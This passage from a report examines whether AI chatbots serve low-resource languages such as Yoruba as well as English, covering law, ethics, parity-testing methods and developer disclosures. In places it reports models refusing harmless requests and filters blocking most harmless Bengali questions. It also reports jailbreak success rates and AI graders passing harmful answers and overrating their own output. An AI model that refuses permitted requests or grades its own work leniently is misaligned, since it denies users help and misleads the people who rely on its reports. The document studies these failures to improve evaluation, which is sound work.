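| US clinic, hospital or insurer that takes HHS money | Give each person with limited English proficiency meaningful access, offer qualified interpreters, have a translator check important machine translations, and avoid discrimination through clinical tools | An explicit duty to test or review answers that a chatbot composes |
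| Other US public agency that takes federal money | Avoid intentional discrimination by national origin | Unintended language gaps, where the funding department has repealed its disparate-impact rules |
| Colorado lender, landlord or employer that uses AI in decisions, from January 2027 | Give accessible notices, explain unfavourable results, let people correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review | A duty to look for language gaps |
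| California clinic | Label AI messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional reviews them first | The language of the label |
| EU deployer of a high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and provide competent oversight | A maximum gap between languages |
| US consumer app that takes no federal money | Avoid deceptive claims and unfair practices | A duty to provide interpreters or to test every language it offers |

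## Why would worse service in one language wrong its users?

An app maker that takes no federal money and makes no claims about accuracy could offer a poor Yoruba service without clearly breaking any law, but it might still wrong its users. The reasons to think so concern trust, discrimination and the fair sharing of the burdens of linguistic difference, and they don't apply equally to every deployer.

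### Trust that users cannot check

One argument starts from the offer itself:

1. By offering a service in a language, a deployer invites speakers of that language to rely on it.
2. Those users usually can't tell how reliable it is.
3. Anyone who invites reliance that others can't check should make sure the service deserves it, or warn them where it doesn't.
4. Therefore, a deployer wrongs its Yoruba-speaking users if it offers them, without warning, a service that it knows or could easily discover is unreliable.

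There is some evidence that users can't judge a model's reliability from its answers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two other models the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to say how sure they were. When GPT-4o expressed near-certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Bilingual people then saw hard geography questions with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied heavily on confident openings in every language. They were also more likely to rely on hesitant openings in Japanese, whose speakers routinely hedge more, than in English.

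These models date from 2024 and none of the five languages is low-resource, so the figures may not hold for Yoruba today. Still, they suggest that a cautious tone does not work well in place of a warning.

Whether a menu option invites trust is more debatable. A deployer could reply that by listing Yoruba it promises only to answer in Yoruba. That reply is hard to accept from a clinic, because patients see its name above the chatbot and expect its usual standard of care. The reply is more plausible for a general chatbot that answers in whatever language it receives. Anthropic says that Claude can handle most of the world's written languages, so if the clinic's chatbot runs on Claude, a patient who writes in Tigrinya might get a fluent answer even though nobody at the clinic decided to offer Tigrinya. The clinic could have foreseen that she would trust the answer, even though it didn't invite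 her to.

Deployers also rely on what developers tell them. In mid-2026, Anthropic called Claude "a reliable choice for multilingual applications" in its customer guide, a phrase missing from the November version. A clinic that accepted this claim without checking it would have passed that confidence on to its patients.

The argument from reliance does not imply that service must be equal across languages. A chatbot that gets 5% of questions wrong in English and 6% in Yoruba may be reliable enough in both, while one that gets 22% wrong in every language is not reliable enough in any. The gap matters mainly because the clinic's managers probably judge the chatbot by its English answers, and so overestimate how reliable it is for their Yoruba-speaking patients.

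### When a gap becomes discrimination

A second argument does concern the difference between groups:

1. A person's language is closely tied to their national origin.
2. Worse service in Yoruba therefore puts people of particular origins at a disadvantage.
3. A deployer that knows about the gap and could reduce it at reasonable cost has no good justification for leaving it.
4. It is wrong to disadvantage people of particular origins without a good justification.
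5. Therefore, leaving a known and avoidable gap is wrongful discrimination.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard accounts define discrimination as acting because a person belongs to a socially important group. A clinic that buys a cheap model to save money isn't doing that. A charge of discrimination against the clinic has to be one of indirect discrimination, which is about a policy's unequal effects.

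In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen denies that such effects are always unjust. Getting less of one benefit may be acceptable if the overall distribution is fair, and group averages hide differences between individuals. A wealthy Yoruba-speaking surgeon who gets a poor answer may be much better off than an English-speaking cleaner who gets a good one. He also raises the levelling-down objection that if inequality between groups is unjust in itself, the clinic could remove the injustice by giving English-speaking patients worse answers too, which would help nobody.

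That objection is persuasive against the claim that the gap itself is the wrong. It is weaker against the argument above that the clinic could have given Yoruba speakers better answers at modest cost and chose not to. But one might then ask why their origin matters, since the clinic would be just as careless if it neglected a random group of patients.

Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* that some policies are wrong because they add to an injustice that a group has already suffered. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2021), she adds that when past injustice has made data less accurate, improving its accuracy also helps to avoid compounding the injustice. This could apply to Yoruba, since English is Nigeria's official language as a legacy of British rule. It is less convincing for Icelandic, which has little text mainly because it has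 few speakers. Hellman's principle would therefore give Yoruba speakers a stronger complaint than Icelandic speakers about the same gap in service, and a clinic can hardly investigate the history of every language it offers.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) instead finds an injustice in the present. It argues that AI shuts out communities with many speakers and strong oral traditions because nobody has digitised their languages. It calls this a source of hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience. The label seems strained for our patient, who can describe her situation perfectly well but may get a bad answer from the chatbot.

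The argument that worse service in one language is discriminatory is strongest when a deployer knows about the gap and could cheaply reduce it. It is much weaker when no available model does well in that language.

### Who should bear the cost of linguistic difference?

The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs approaches the problem through the cost of learning languages. In *Linguistic Justice* (2002), he considers cases in which one group learns another's language and the other group doesn't reciprocate. His argument, extended to institutions that work in English, runs as follows:

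1. When other people learn English, both they and native English speakers benefit.
2. The learners bear the whole cost.
3. Those who benefit from something should share its cost in proportion to their benefit.
4. Therefore, English speakers, and institutions that work in English, owe something towards the cost of linguistic difference.

The rule of proportionality comes from *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride*, in which Van Parijs considers a tax on native speakers to subsidise everyone else's learning. Under this rule, if learning English costs one group 90 units, and the learners gain 200 while native speakers gain 100, the learners should bear 60 units of the cost and the native speakers 30. In practice, the native speakers bear none of it.

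AI may increase this free benefit. A Nigerian doctor who publishes in English adds to the text that models learn from, so her effort may improve chatbots for people who never had to learn a second language.

One objection is that most people learn English for their own advantage, and it isn't usually unfair to benefit from what others do for themselves. Van Parijs compares native speakers to someone whose father-in-law dusts their shared home before anyone else notices the dust. But if the father-in-law dusts because he likes a spotless house, it is unclear whether the others owe him anything. Even if English speakers collectively owe something, it doesn't follow that a particular clinic should pay. The argument supports public funding better than it supports a charge on deployers.

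Alan Patten's argument applies more directly to the clinic. In *Political Theory and Language Policy* (2001), he points out that a state can do without an official religion but has to run its hospitals in some language. An English-only service is therefore a choice in favour of English speakers, not a neutral starting point. His argument can be put this way:

1. Public institutions should treat the people they serve as equals.
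2. One good way to do this is to devote the same resources per person to serving each language group.
3. Therefore, they should do so unless there is a strong reason to depart from it, such as helping people to integrate or saving a language from sudden collapse.

People have several interests in using their own language with public institutions, including respect and the survival of their community. Communication is the most relevant one here, and Patten thinks it is especially important in stressful places such as hospitals and courts, even for people who are fairly fluent in the majority language. This interest alone wouldn't require the clinic to have a separate Yoruba-speaking department, since a good interpreter or bilingual staff could satisfy it.

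Equal spending per person can still produce very unequal service. If the clinic spends $5 on language support for each of its 6,000 Spanish speakers and 80 Yoruba speakers, it has $30,000 for Spanish and $400 for Yoruba. If a proper test of the chatbot costs $3,000 per language, it would take a tenth of the Spanish budget but cost more than seven times the Yoruba budget. Patten accepts that smaller groups may get less, such as primary care in their language but not the full range of specialist care. A rival principle would equalise the service and spend more per person on smaller groups. It better suits the question about tuberculosis tablets, where the danger is the same in any language.

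Patten mostly sets immigrants aside, but doubts that people give up their claims by moving to another country. He thinks immigrants often care less than national minorities about public recognition of their language, but that doesn't reduce our patient's need to understand her treatment.

His argument is about public institutions, so it applies much more clearly to a publicly funded clinic than to a private app maker. Better technology might eventually make the dispute less important, but even perfect translation would remove these injustices only if everyone had access to it, as Cardiff University's *An Existentialist Challenge to the Babel Fish* (2025) argues.

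### Four replies from the deployer

The app maker has no general duty to offer Yoruba, since no one has a right to a free product in every language. But once it offers Yoruba, it has a duty to the users who rely on it. Similarly, no one has to run a soup kitchen, but someone who does may not serve spoiled soup at one of the tables. The clinic has less freedom because it already owes its patients care that they can understand.

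Nobody can serve thousands of languages, but as Patten observes, it doesn't follow that an institution should serve only one. The clinic can choose languages by how many patients speak them and how much is at stake, much as the four-factor test does. But if it offers 50 languages, it can't reasonably claim that 50 are too many to check.

A chatbot that works less well in a patient's language still adds an option if she can also reach a nurse and knows when she should. If the chatbot replaces the telephone line, it takes an option away. Whether she would be worse off without the chatbot depends on where she would turn instead, but even if it helps her, that wouldn't excuse a defect the deployer could have fixed cheaply.

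Deployers didn't cause the shortage of Yoruba text, but they do choose the model and the price tier. The supply of Yoruba text is the same whichever Claude model a clinic buys, yet moving from the weakest to the strongest removes nearly nine-tenths of the Yoruba shortfall on Anthropic's exam-style test. A deployer therefore can't easily claim that it had no choice, except about the part of the gap that remains with the best model it could reasonably afford.

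What is reasonable depends on the cost. Suppose the stronger model costs 10 cents a message and the weaker one 1 cent, and each of the clinic's 40,000 patients sends 50 messages a year. Moving everyone to the stronger model would cost an extra $180,000 a year. Moving only the 80 Yoruba speakers would cost an extra $360, or about $850 if the additional tokens made their messages 2.37 times as expensive.

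The cheaper plan could instead be unfair to English speakers. Under the English scores assumed earlier, Yoruba speakers with the strongest model would get about 6 wrong answers in a hundred, while English speakers with the weakest model would get 10. A mid-priced model for Yoruba might bring the two error rates closer together. Cost is still a weak objection when there are so few Yoruba speakers, because the clinic pays for the stronger model by the message.

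### Dividing the duty

Most of the cost of testing and training, by contrast, is fixed. If a good set of Yoruba medical questions costs $100,000 to make, a clinic with 80 Yoruba-speaking patients would pay $1,250 per patient. Spread over 42 million Yoruba speakers, the same sum comes to about a quarter of a cent per person. Work that every deployer needs should therefore be done once, and the developer is usually best placed to do it.

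The position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 207 studies, argues that speakers of low-resource languages face a "dual curse" of more harm and less relevance. In these languages, models produce harmful content more readily, follow instructions less well and refuse harmless requests. In the main study it cites, harmful output from GPT-4 rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, while the share of instructions the model followed fell to about 80%.

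Those figures date from 2024, and Lucas and colleagues say they need replication. Zhang and colleagues found that six of 16 commercial models gave unsafe answers most often in English, so the pattern isn't universal.

The paper's explanation matters more for dividing the duty. During safety training, the main model learns from scores that a second model, called a reward model, gives its answers. In low-resource languages, the reward models in the cited research picked the better answer 49% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. If the scores are noise, more training of this kind won't help, and Lucas and colleagues want developers to teach safety earlier, while the model is first learning from text. They doubt that larger models will solve the problem. The best Claude model's strong Yoruba scores give some reason for more optimism, though they measure knowledge rather than safety. Either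 way, a clinic can't repair this training because it has no access to it.

The paper makes these requests:

| Who | What Lucas and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Include low-resource languages in safety tests from the start, and report each language separately |
| Industry | Treat safety in every language as a core requirement, pay for more human raters, publish rates of harmful answers and mistaken refusals by language, and disclose which languages a product supports and how well |
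| Regulators | Require safety reports by language, and support new datasets and local raters |
| Civil society | Document failures in local languages and build independent auditing |

The term "industry" obscures an important difference between developers and deployers. Hiring raters and changing early training are tasks for a developer, but a deployer such as a clinic can disclose how well its own chatbot works in Yoruba.

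Developers have accepted part of this in principle. At a summit in India in February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI signed commitments that include safety testing in more languages, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The commitments are not binding. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to publish detailed results and let independent researchers test their models.

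Even a generous developer can't meet the deployer's responsibilities for it. Bhatia and colleagues note that a health test translated from English may leave out questions that Indian patients ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West. The clinic can more easily learn what its Yoruba speakers ask about their tablets, which words they use and whom they would consult without the chatbot. It also chooses the model and controls the menu and the staffing.

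Neither party has much reason to pay for a language with no market. The same $100,000 set of questions would cost $2 for each of the 50,000 speakers of Kalaallisut, and competitors could then use it for free. More than half the world's people lack strong digital support for their first language, according to the *Series Editor's Preface* to Janny Leung's book on internet platforms.

Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, proposes that governments fund language datasets as public infrastructure, including for signed languages, and pay the communities that create and check them. She also wants governments to refuse to buy systems that haven't been shown to work reliably in the languages the public uses. That would give developers a commercial reason to improve, but it might leave agencies with nothing to buy for the smallest languages, so governments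 need to fund the datasets first.

Public funding doesn't entitle a government or a company to a community's language. Lucas and colleagues cite Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data. They suggest letting a community allow research but forbid commercial use, or refuse all use. A community that refuses might get a worse chatbot, but its members would have made that choice themselves.

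## How can a deployer test whether languages are served equally well?

Published scores suggest that the clinic network's chatbot is probably weaker in Yoruba than in English, but they don't measure how often it misleads Yoruba-speaking patients. They come from tests that used other people's questions and left out the clinic's instructions to the model. To learn about its own service, the clinic needs a parity test with matching questions in both languages, the same grading rules, and a largest acceptable gap in scores chosen beforehand.

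### Choose the task and the errors that matter

The chatbot books appointments and answers questions about medicines, and each job needs its own test. A booking is easy to check because software can compare the new calendar entry with the correct one. An answer about medicines needs a grader who works from a written list of faults. For the patient who wants to stop her tuberculosis tablets, the list might include telling her that she may stop, failing to refer her to a nurse, and replying in English. The clinic should also mark the faults that could injure someone and count them separately.

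A test should also count refusals of harmless questions as failures. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused every medical question in Yoruba would get a perfect safety score. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Of the 27 that tested safety, only five systematically measured how often systems refuse or block harmless text. One of those five tested filters designed to stop attacks by blocking text that a model rates as unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali.

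### Write or translate the questions

Machine-translating a test set costs very little. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated 2,113 English test items into 11 languages. They projected a cost of $97 with the model they chose and $145 with one that made fewer formatting errors, both well under a cent per translation. Checking the translations is more expensive. Their software could confirm that a translation was complete, but not that it kept the original meaning. In their audit, 1.2% of translations had passed the format checks but were still in English.

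An unchecked translation can decide the outcome of a test. In *HealMed*, the experts' corrections moved scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu by more, on average, than the three points a clinic might allow. Translation quality varies by language. Bilingual reviewers of *CLINIC* (2025), a set of health questions, gave the Spanish translations an average of 4.44 and the Swahili ones 3.41, on a scale where 3 meant "adequate but needs edits". French averaged only 3.47, so the problem isn't limited to low-resource languages. If a question is wrong in one language, the clinic should drop it from the test in both languages. *M3Kang* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, recommends this but warns that the set can shrink quickly when it covers many languages.

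A faithfully translated test can still require facts that are wrong for the users' country. In one widely used benchmark, a case about chest pain rewards answers that give Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, gave 18 models a Japanese translation of this case three times each. None of the 54 answers met the translated criterion, although 48 gave the correct Japanese number, 119. Across the cases where only the grading criteria had changed, rewording a criterion changed 17.7% of verdicts on identical answers, compared with 7.3% when the researchers regraded answers against unchanged criteria. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. For the clinic, the Yoruba questions should keep American emergency numbers and medicines.

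Questions that Yoruba speakers write themselves can include things a translator would probably not think of, such as mixed Yoruba and English or missing tone marks. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian benchmark on which models seemed safe in formal Indonesian but gave unsafe answers far more often in colloquial Indonesian and regional languages. Two-thirds of the safety benchmarks they reviewed covered only the standard form of a language.

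But separately written questions are hard to compare with English ones, because one set may be easier. In a hate speech detection contest, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, and 0.81 in English. The organisers said this was partly because the Bodo examples were easier and human labellers agreed on them more often. The clinic could get most of the benefit of both methods by writing half its questions in English and half in Yoruba, then translating each half into the other language.

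### Run the service that patients use

The test should use the same model, system prompt, effort setting, leaflets and filters as the clinic's chatbot. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure can come from either. The brief is about much graver dangers, but this advice also suits a clinic. If the bare model answers a Yoruba question correctly and the clinic's chatbot doesn't, the clinic can probably fix the fault itself.

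Answers to the same question vary between attempts, and Zhang and colleagues found that they vary more in low-resource languages. The clinic should therefore ask each question several times. Counting the repeated answers as separate questions, however, would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Decide who grades the answers

Ideally, two Yoruba-speaking health workers would grade every answer. Few clinics have them, so a clinic might use an AI grader instead. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise that tested how far such graders can be trusted across languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise, which also involved government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

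The teams started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). They produced over 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and then people judged the same answers.

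The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages trailed English slightly, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. But on privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

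Averages concealed some of these differences. French and English scores were only about 1% apart overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of requests for private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking.

The AI grader disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, the figure was 5% or less, so having plenty of digital text did not guarantee reliable grading. Many of the Japanese disagreements were only about whether an acceptable answer counted as a refusal. The ones about harm are more worrying. These are the results for the Japanese prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property:

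| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the AI grader | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers that the AI grader passed | 40 | 19 |

The AI grader never failed an answer that people had accepted, so all its mistakes about harm made the models look safer. It would have put Model 1's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%. If such a grader were accurate in English, a real ten-point gap between English and Japanese could disappear from the results.

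The automated grader's most common mistake was to pass answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In Telugu, many answers had nothing to do with the question. Human graders marked these as harmless, but a patient who received one would get no help.

Most of these results come from a single run, and some languages had only one human grader. The Japanese graders could also see the AI's verdicts, which may have influenced their own, so the real disagreement could be larger.

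Newer AI graders can do better. Hisada and colleagues tested nine of them in Japanese against verdicts that a group including physicians had reached through discussion. The best grader scored 0.85 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual physicians scored 0.76 against each other. Yet in *HealMed*, the AI grader's agreement with medical experts in Japanese was 0.11, on a different measure whose maximum is also 1.

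The type of question probably explains much of this contrast. Hisada and colleagues asked whether an answer met one specific criterion, such as giving the right emergency number, whereas the *HealMed* grader rated broad qualities such as completeness. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) also used specific criteria, and its AI grader agreed with trained people about 95% of the time in both English and Chinese. A clinic that uses an AI grader should therefore give it yes-or-no questions.

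None of this shows that an AI can grade Yoruba. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found one in which three models scored Yoruba answers without any human check. It also cites evidence that models overrate their own writing, and that GPT-4 gave overly generous scores most often in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

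A deployer that lets a model grade itself risks both problems. If the model has wrongly learned that two months of tuberculosis tablets are enough, it will probably mark that answer as correct. A different model is a safer grader, but it may have the same gap in knowledge. The clinic should therefore have two Yoruba-speaking health workers grade at least 100 answers in each language without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. If the AI grader has passed serious errors, people should grade the rest. Even for German, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) recommends having physicians check AI graders, although it found that strong ones came close to physicians' agreement with one another.

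### Choose a measure and a margin

The clinic also has to choose how to express the gap, since a difference of three points can go with very different ratios:

| Wrong answers in English | Wrong answers in Yoruba | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 |
| 5% | 8% | 3 points | 1.6 |
| 22% | 25% | 3 points | 1.1 |

The difference in percentage points is the best main measure for most purposes because it shows how many extra answers are wrong per hundred questions. The ratio highlights gaps that matter when errors are rare, but it is unstable. For example, one serious error in English and three in Yoruba give a ratio of 3, based on a difference of only two answers. Three extra serious errors per hundred would be far too many, so the clinic should set a separate, much lower ceiling for serious errors in each language.

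A small test can miss a large gap between languages, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that they are served equally well. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that models averaged 77.3% in their home country's language and 65.0% in others. The 12-point gap was not statistically significant, partly because the first group had only ten results. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), another comparison across languages, rightly treats such results as inconclusive.

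A non-inferiority test, like the one for the LingualAI interpreting app, puts the burden of proof on the service. The chatbot passes only if the whole plausible range for how much its Yoruba error rate exceeds its English error rate lies below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the standard form of the test.

The margin is a judgement about how much worse a service may acceptably be, and statistics can't determine it. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points. Of the 12 models that passed, four had measurable gaps between the languages. The largest gap was about 4.8 points, which would have failed a three-point margin.

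*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) suggests a less arbitrary way to set the margin. It compared compressed programming models with fuller versions and used a margin of three points, less than the smallest improvement from moving up a model size (5.2 points). By the same reasoning, if the next model up would cut the clinic's Yoruba errors by five points, the margin should be less than five. Otherwise, the clinic could pass the test despite a gap it could have closed by paying for the larger model.

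### Work out how many questions to ask

For separate sets of questions in the two languages, the number needed in each is approximately:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / *m*²

Here *p* and *q* are the expected error rates in English and Yoruba, and *m* is the margin. A one-sided significance level of 5% makes *z*₁ 1.645, so a chatbot whose true gap equals the margin would pass one time in 20. Power of 80% makes *z*₂ 0.84, so a chatbot with no gap would pass four times in five. With 5% errors in both languages and a three-point margin, *n* is (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.095 / 0.0009, or about 650.

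Suppose the chatbot then gets 33 of 650 questions wrong in English. It passes with up to 38 wrong answers in Yoruba and fails with 39 or more. The cut-off is well below the roughly 52 wrong answers that would match the three-point margin, because the test has to allow for luck.

The number of questions rises steeply as the margin shrinks or a real gap appears:

| Margin | True errors, English | True errors, Yoruba | Questions per language |
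|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% | 5% | 650 |
| 3 points | 5% | 6% | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 5% | 5% | 5,900 |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own sample sizes, which are minimums that assume no real difference. It adds that asking enough questions makes a test informative but doesn't guarantee that the model will pass.

Asking the same questions in both languages can reduce the number needed. The comparison then depends on how often the chatbot is right in one language and wrong in the other. If half its errors in each language occur on the same questions, about 340 pairs are enough. The Korean team in the joint exercise compared jailbreaking attempts this way and found that 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English.

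Rare, serious errors need a different calculation. If 300 answers contain none, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a chatbot with that rate would produce 300 answers without a serious error about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). If the clinic's 80 Yoruba-speaking patients each sent 50 medical questions a year, a 1% rate would mean 40 serious errors a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 answers with no serious errors.

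### Repeat the test after every update

A pass applies only to the version that the clinic tested. The clinic should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and ask its supplier to give notice of updates. It should compare each new version with a fixed standard, not just with the previous version. Otherwise, four updates that each lowered the Yoruba score by one point could all pass a three-point margin.

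Rerunning a failed test until the chatbot passes would also invalidate the result. A chatbot whose gap equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing a single test but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test questions and replacing them regularly, because a model may learn published questions during training and then do better on the test than with real patients.

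### What this costs a small clinic

Most of the cost is people's time. Mustafa and Wu report that one project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt test material into 28 languages. Suppose the clinic pays $54 an hour to have translations checked, at ten minutes each, and $60 an hour for two health workers to grade every answer, at five minutes each.

| Test | Checking translations | Grading | Total |
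|---|---|---|---|
| 650 questions per language, all graded by people | $5,850 | $13,000 | $18,850 |
| 100 questions per language, all graded by people | $900 | $2,000 | $2,900 |
| 650 shared questions, AI grader checked on 100 answers per language | None | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The full test would cost about $236 for each of the 80 Yoruba speakers. The 100-question test is affordable but could show only that the gap was under about eight points. It is still worth running because it would probably detect a chatbot that got 22% of answers wrong in Yoruba and 5% in English.

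With a shared test set, the clinic could run the larger test for less than the small one, if the AI grader proved reliable. No clinic could build such a set alone. *HealMed* took 23 experts two years, and it doesn't cover Yoruba. A developer, a public body or a group of clinics could pay for a Yoruba set once, keep the questions private, and run each deployer's chatbot on them. The clinic should still add questions from its own patients, because a good score on a shared test is uncertain evidence of how a chatbot will handle real messages. Mustafa and Wu found only one safety benchmark that had been validated in a live service.

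### Equal scores and unequal harm

Parity testing can miss differences in harm if it only compares overall scores. A medical chatbot might get 5% of answers wrong in both English and Yoruba, but the English errors might mostly be missing minor side effects, while the Yoruba errors are mostly wrong lengths of treatment. Deployers can solve this by counting serious errors separately.

It doesn't account for the same mistake doing more damage in one language than in another. An English speaker who gets a wrong answer may notice that it contradicts the leaflet in the box, while a Yoruba speaker who can't read the leaflet has nothing to compare it with. The clinic could set a smaller margin for patients who have no other source of advice. That would require more questions, so the patients who need the strictest test may be those for whom it is hardest to carry out.

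The other objection is that a deployer can reach parity by making English worse. Suppose the clinic's present model gets 5% of answers wrong in English and 9% in Yoruba, and a cheaper one gets 10% and 11% wrong. With a three-point margin, the present model fails and the cheaper one could pass in a large enough test, even though it makes more errors in both languages. Lippert-Rasmussen raises this levelling-down problem about equality in general.

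A deployer can fix this by requiring a minimum standard in each language as well as parity. If the clinic allowed no more than 8% wrong answers in any language, the current model would fail only in Yoruba and the cheaper one would fail in both languages, so the clinic would gain nothing by switching.

Even if every language has to meet the minimum, the clinic should still compare languages, because the minimum is partly a guess about what the technology can do, and the English result helps to correct it. If the chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong in English and 7% in Yoruba, both meet the 8% standard. But the English result shows that the chatbot can do much better on these questions, so the clinic has reason to find out why it doesn't in Yoruba.

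## What should users be told?

Once the clinic network has tested its chatbot in Yoruba, it has to decide what to tell the patients who use it. It will find few good examples to copy. Developers publish a fair amount about how well their models work in different languages, but mainly for companies that build products, and patients rarely see this information.

### What companies tell builders and users

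Anthropic gives customers the most detail, in a guide with a table of scores by language and advice to test the languages they use. It gives less in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, where it notes that "output quality varies by language" and reports an average Global-MMLU score of 94.0% across 42 languages. That average could hide a very weak language. If one scored 53% and the other 41 averaged 95%, the overall figure would still be 94%. The guide, which covers the newer Fable 5.2, shows no such weakness in Yoruba, but it has no figures for 27 of the 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa.

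Google warns its cloud customers that performance "might be worse for non-English languages" and says that most of its benchmarks, including all its fairness tests, are in American English. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the September card for a model that also runs in the public Gemini app, reports that the model did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor on a multilingual safety test but 0.4 points better on the main text safety test. Google DeepMind calls the multilingual drop slight, and its reviewers found that nearly all the losses were false alarms or not egregious. But the card doesn't name the languages, so a clinic can't tell whether Yoruba was one of them.

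OpenAI tells its customers less. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August update, both have a footnote linking to a list of supported languages, but neither has a section on how performance differs between languages. The GPT-5.5 Instant card, from May, does include a test of whether answers differ for users with typically male and female names. The language list, in OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT*, has 59 languages besides English, including Somali but not Yoruba. It gives Somali speakers no information about how good the answers are in their language.

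Ordinary users get general warnings. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* reports that a footnote under each Gemini conversation reads "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it". Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells people not to rely on the answers as medical advice. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes six known limitations, including inaccuracy and bias. Neither Google page mentions that answers may be worse in some languages. Google's *Change Gemini's language* warns that some features aren't available in every language, but that warning doesn't cover the accuracy of answers.

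Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists ten languages for Claude's menus and tells users they can "still chat with Claude in any language". A speaker of Yoruba, which isn't on the list, can hold the whole conversation in Yoruba while the text around it, including any warning, is in a different language.

Meta's case is closest to the clinic's, because Meta supplies AI that other businesses use to answer their customers. On its page about these chats, Meta warns that some answers may be inaccurate or inappropriate. The Spanish and Turkish versions of the page each open with a notice, in that language, that the content is not yet available in it, and then give the warning in English. The customers most likely to need the warning therefore can't read it. For its own assistant, Meta advises people not to use the answers for important decisions, again without mentioning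 language.

AWS did disclose in July that its health agent served patients only in English, but it did so in a set of answers for health systems. The disclosure covered which languages the product offered, not how well it worked in them.

Users therefore tend not to learn what developers tell deployers about how well models work in different languages. The clinic has read Anthropic's table and run its own test, but its patients haven't. The law won't necessarily require deployers to share this information, since even California's required notice covers only the use of AI and how to reach a person.

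### Do people heed a warning?

A notice is useful only if it changes what people do. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Rathi and colleagues on confident and hesitant AI answers. It had 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese, who each saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. The researchers then multiplied how often people relied on a confident opening by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded confident:

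| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident opening | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when confident | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Multiplying the rates assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable here because they saw only the opening words of each answer. By this measure, the risk in Japanese was nearly 1.6 times the risk in English.

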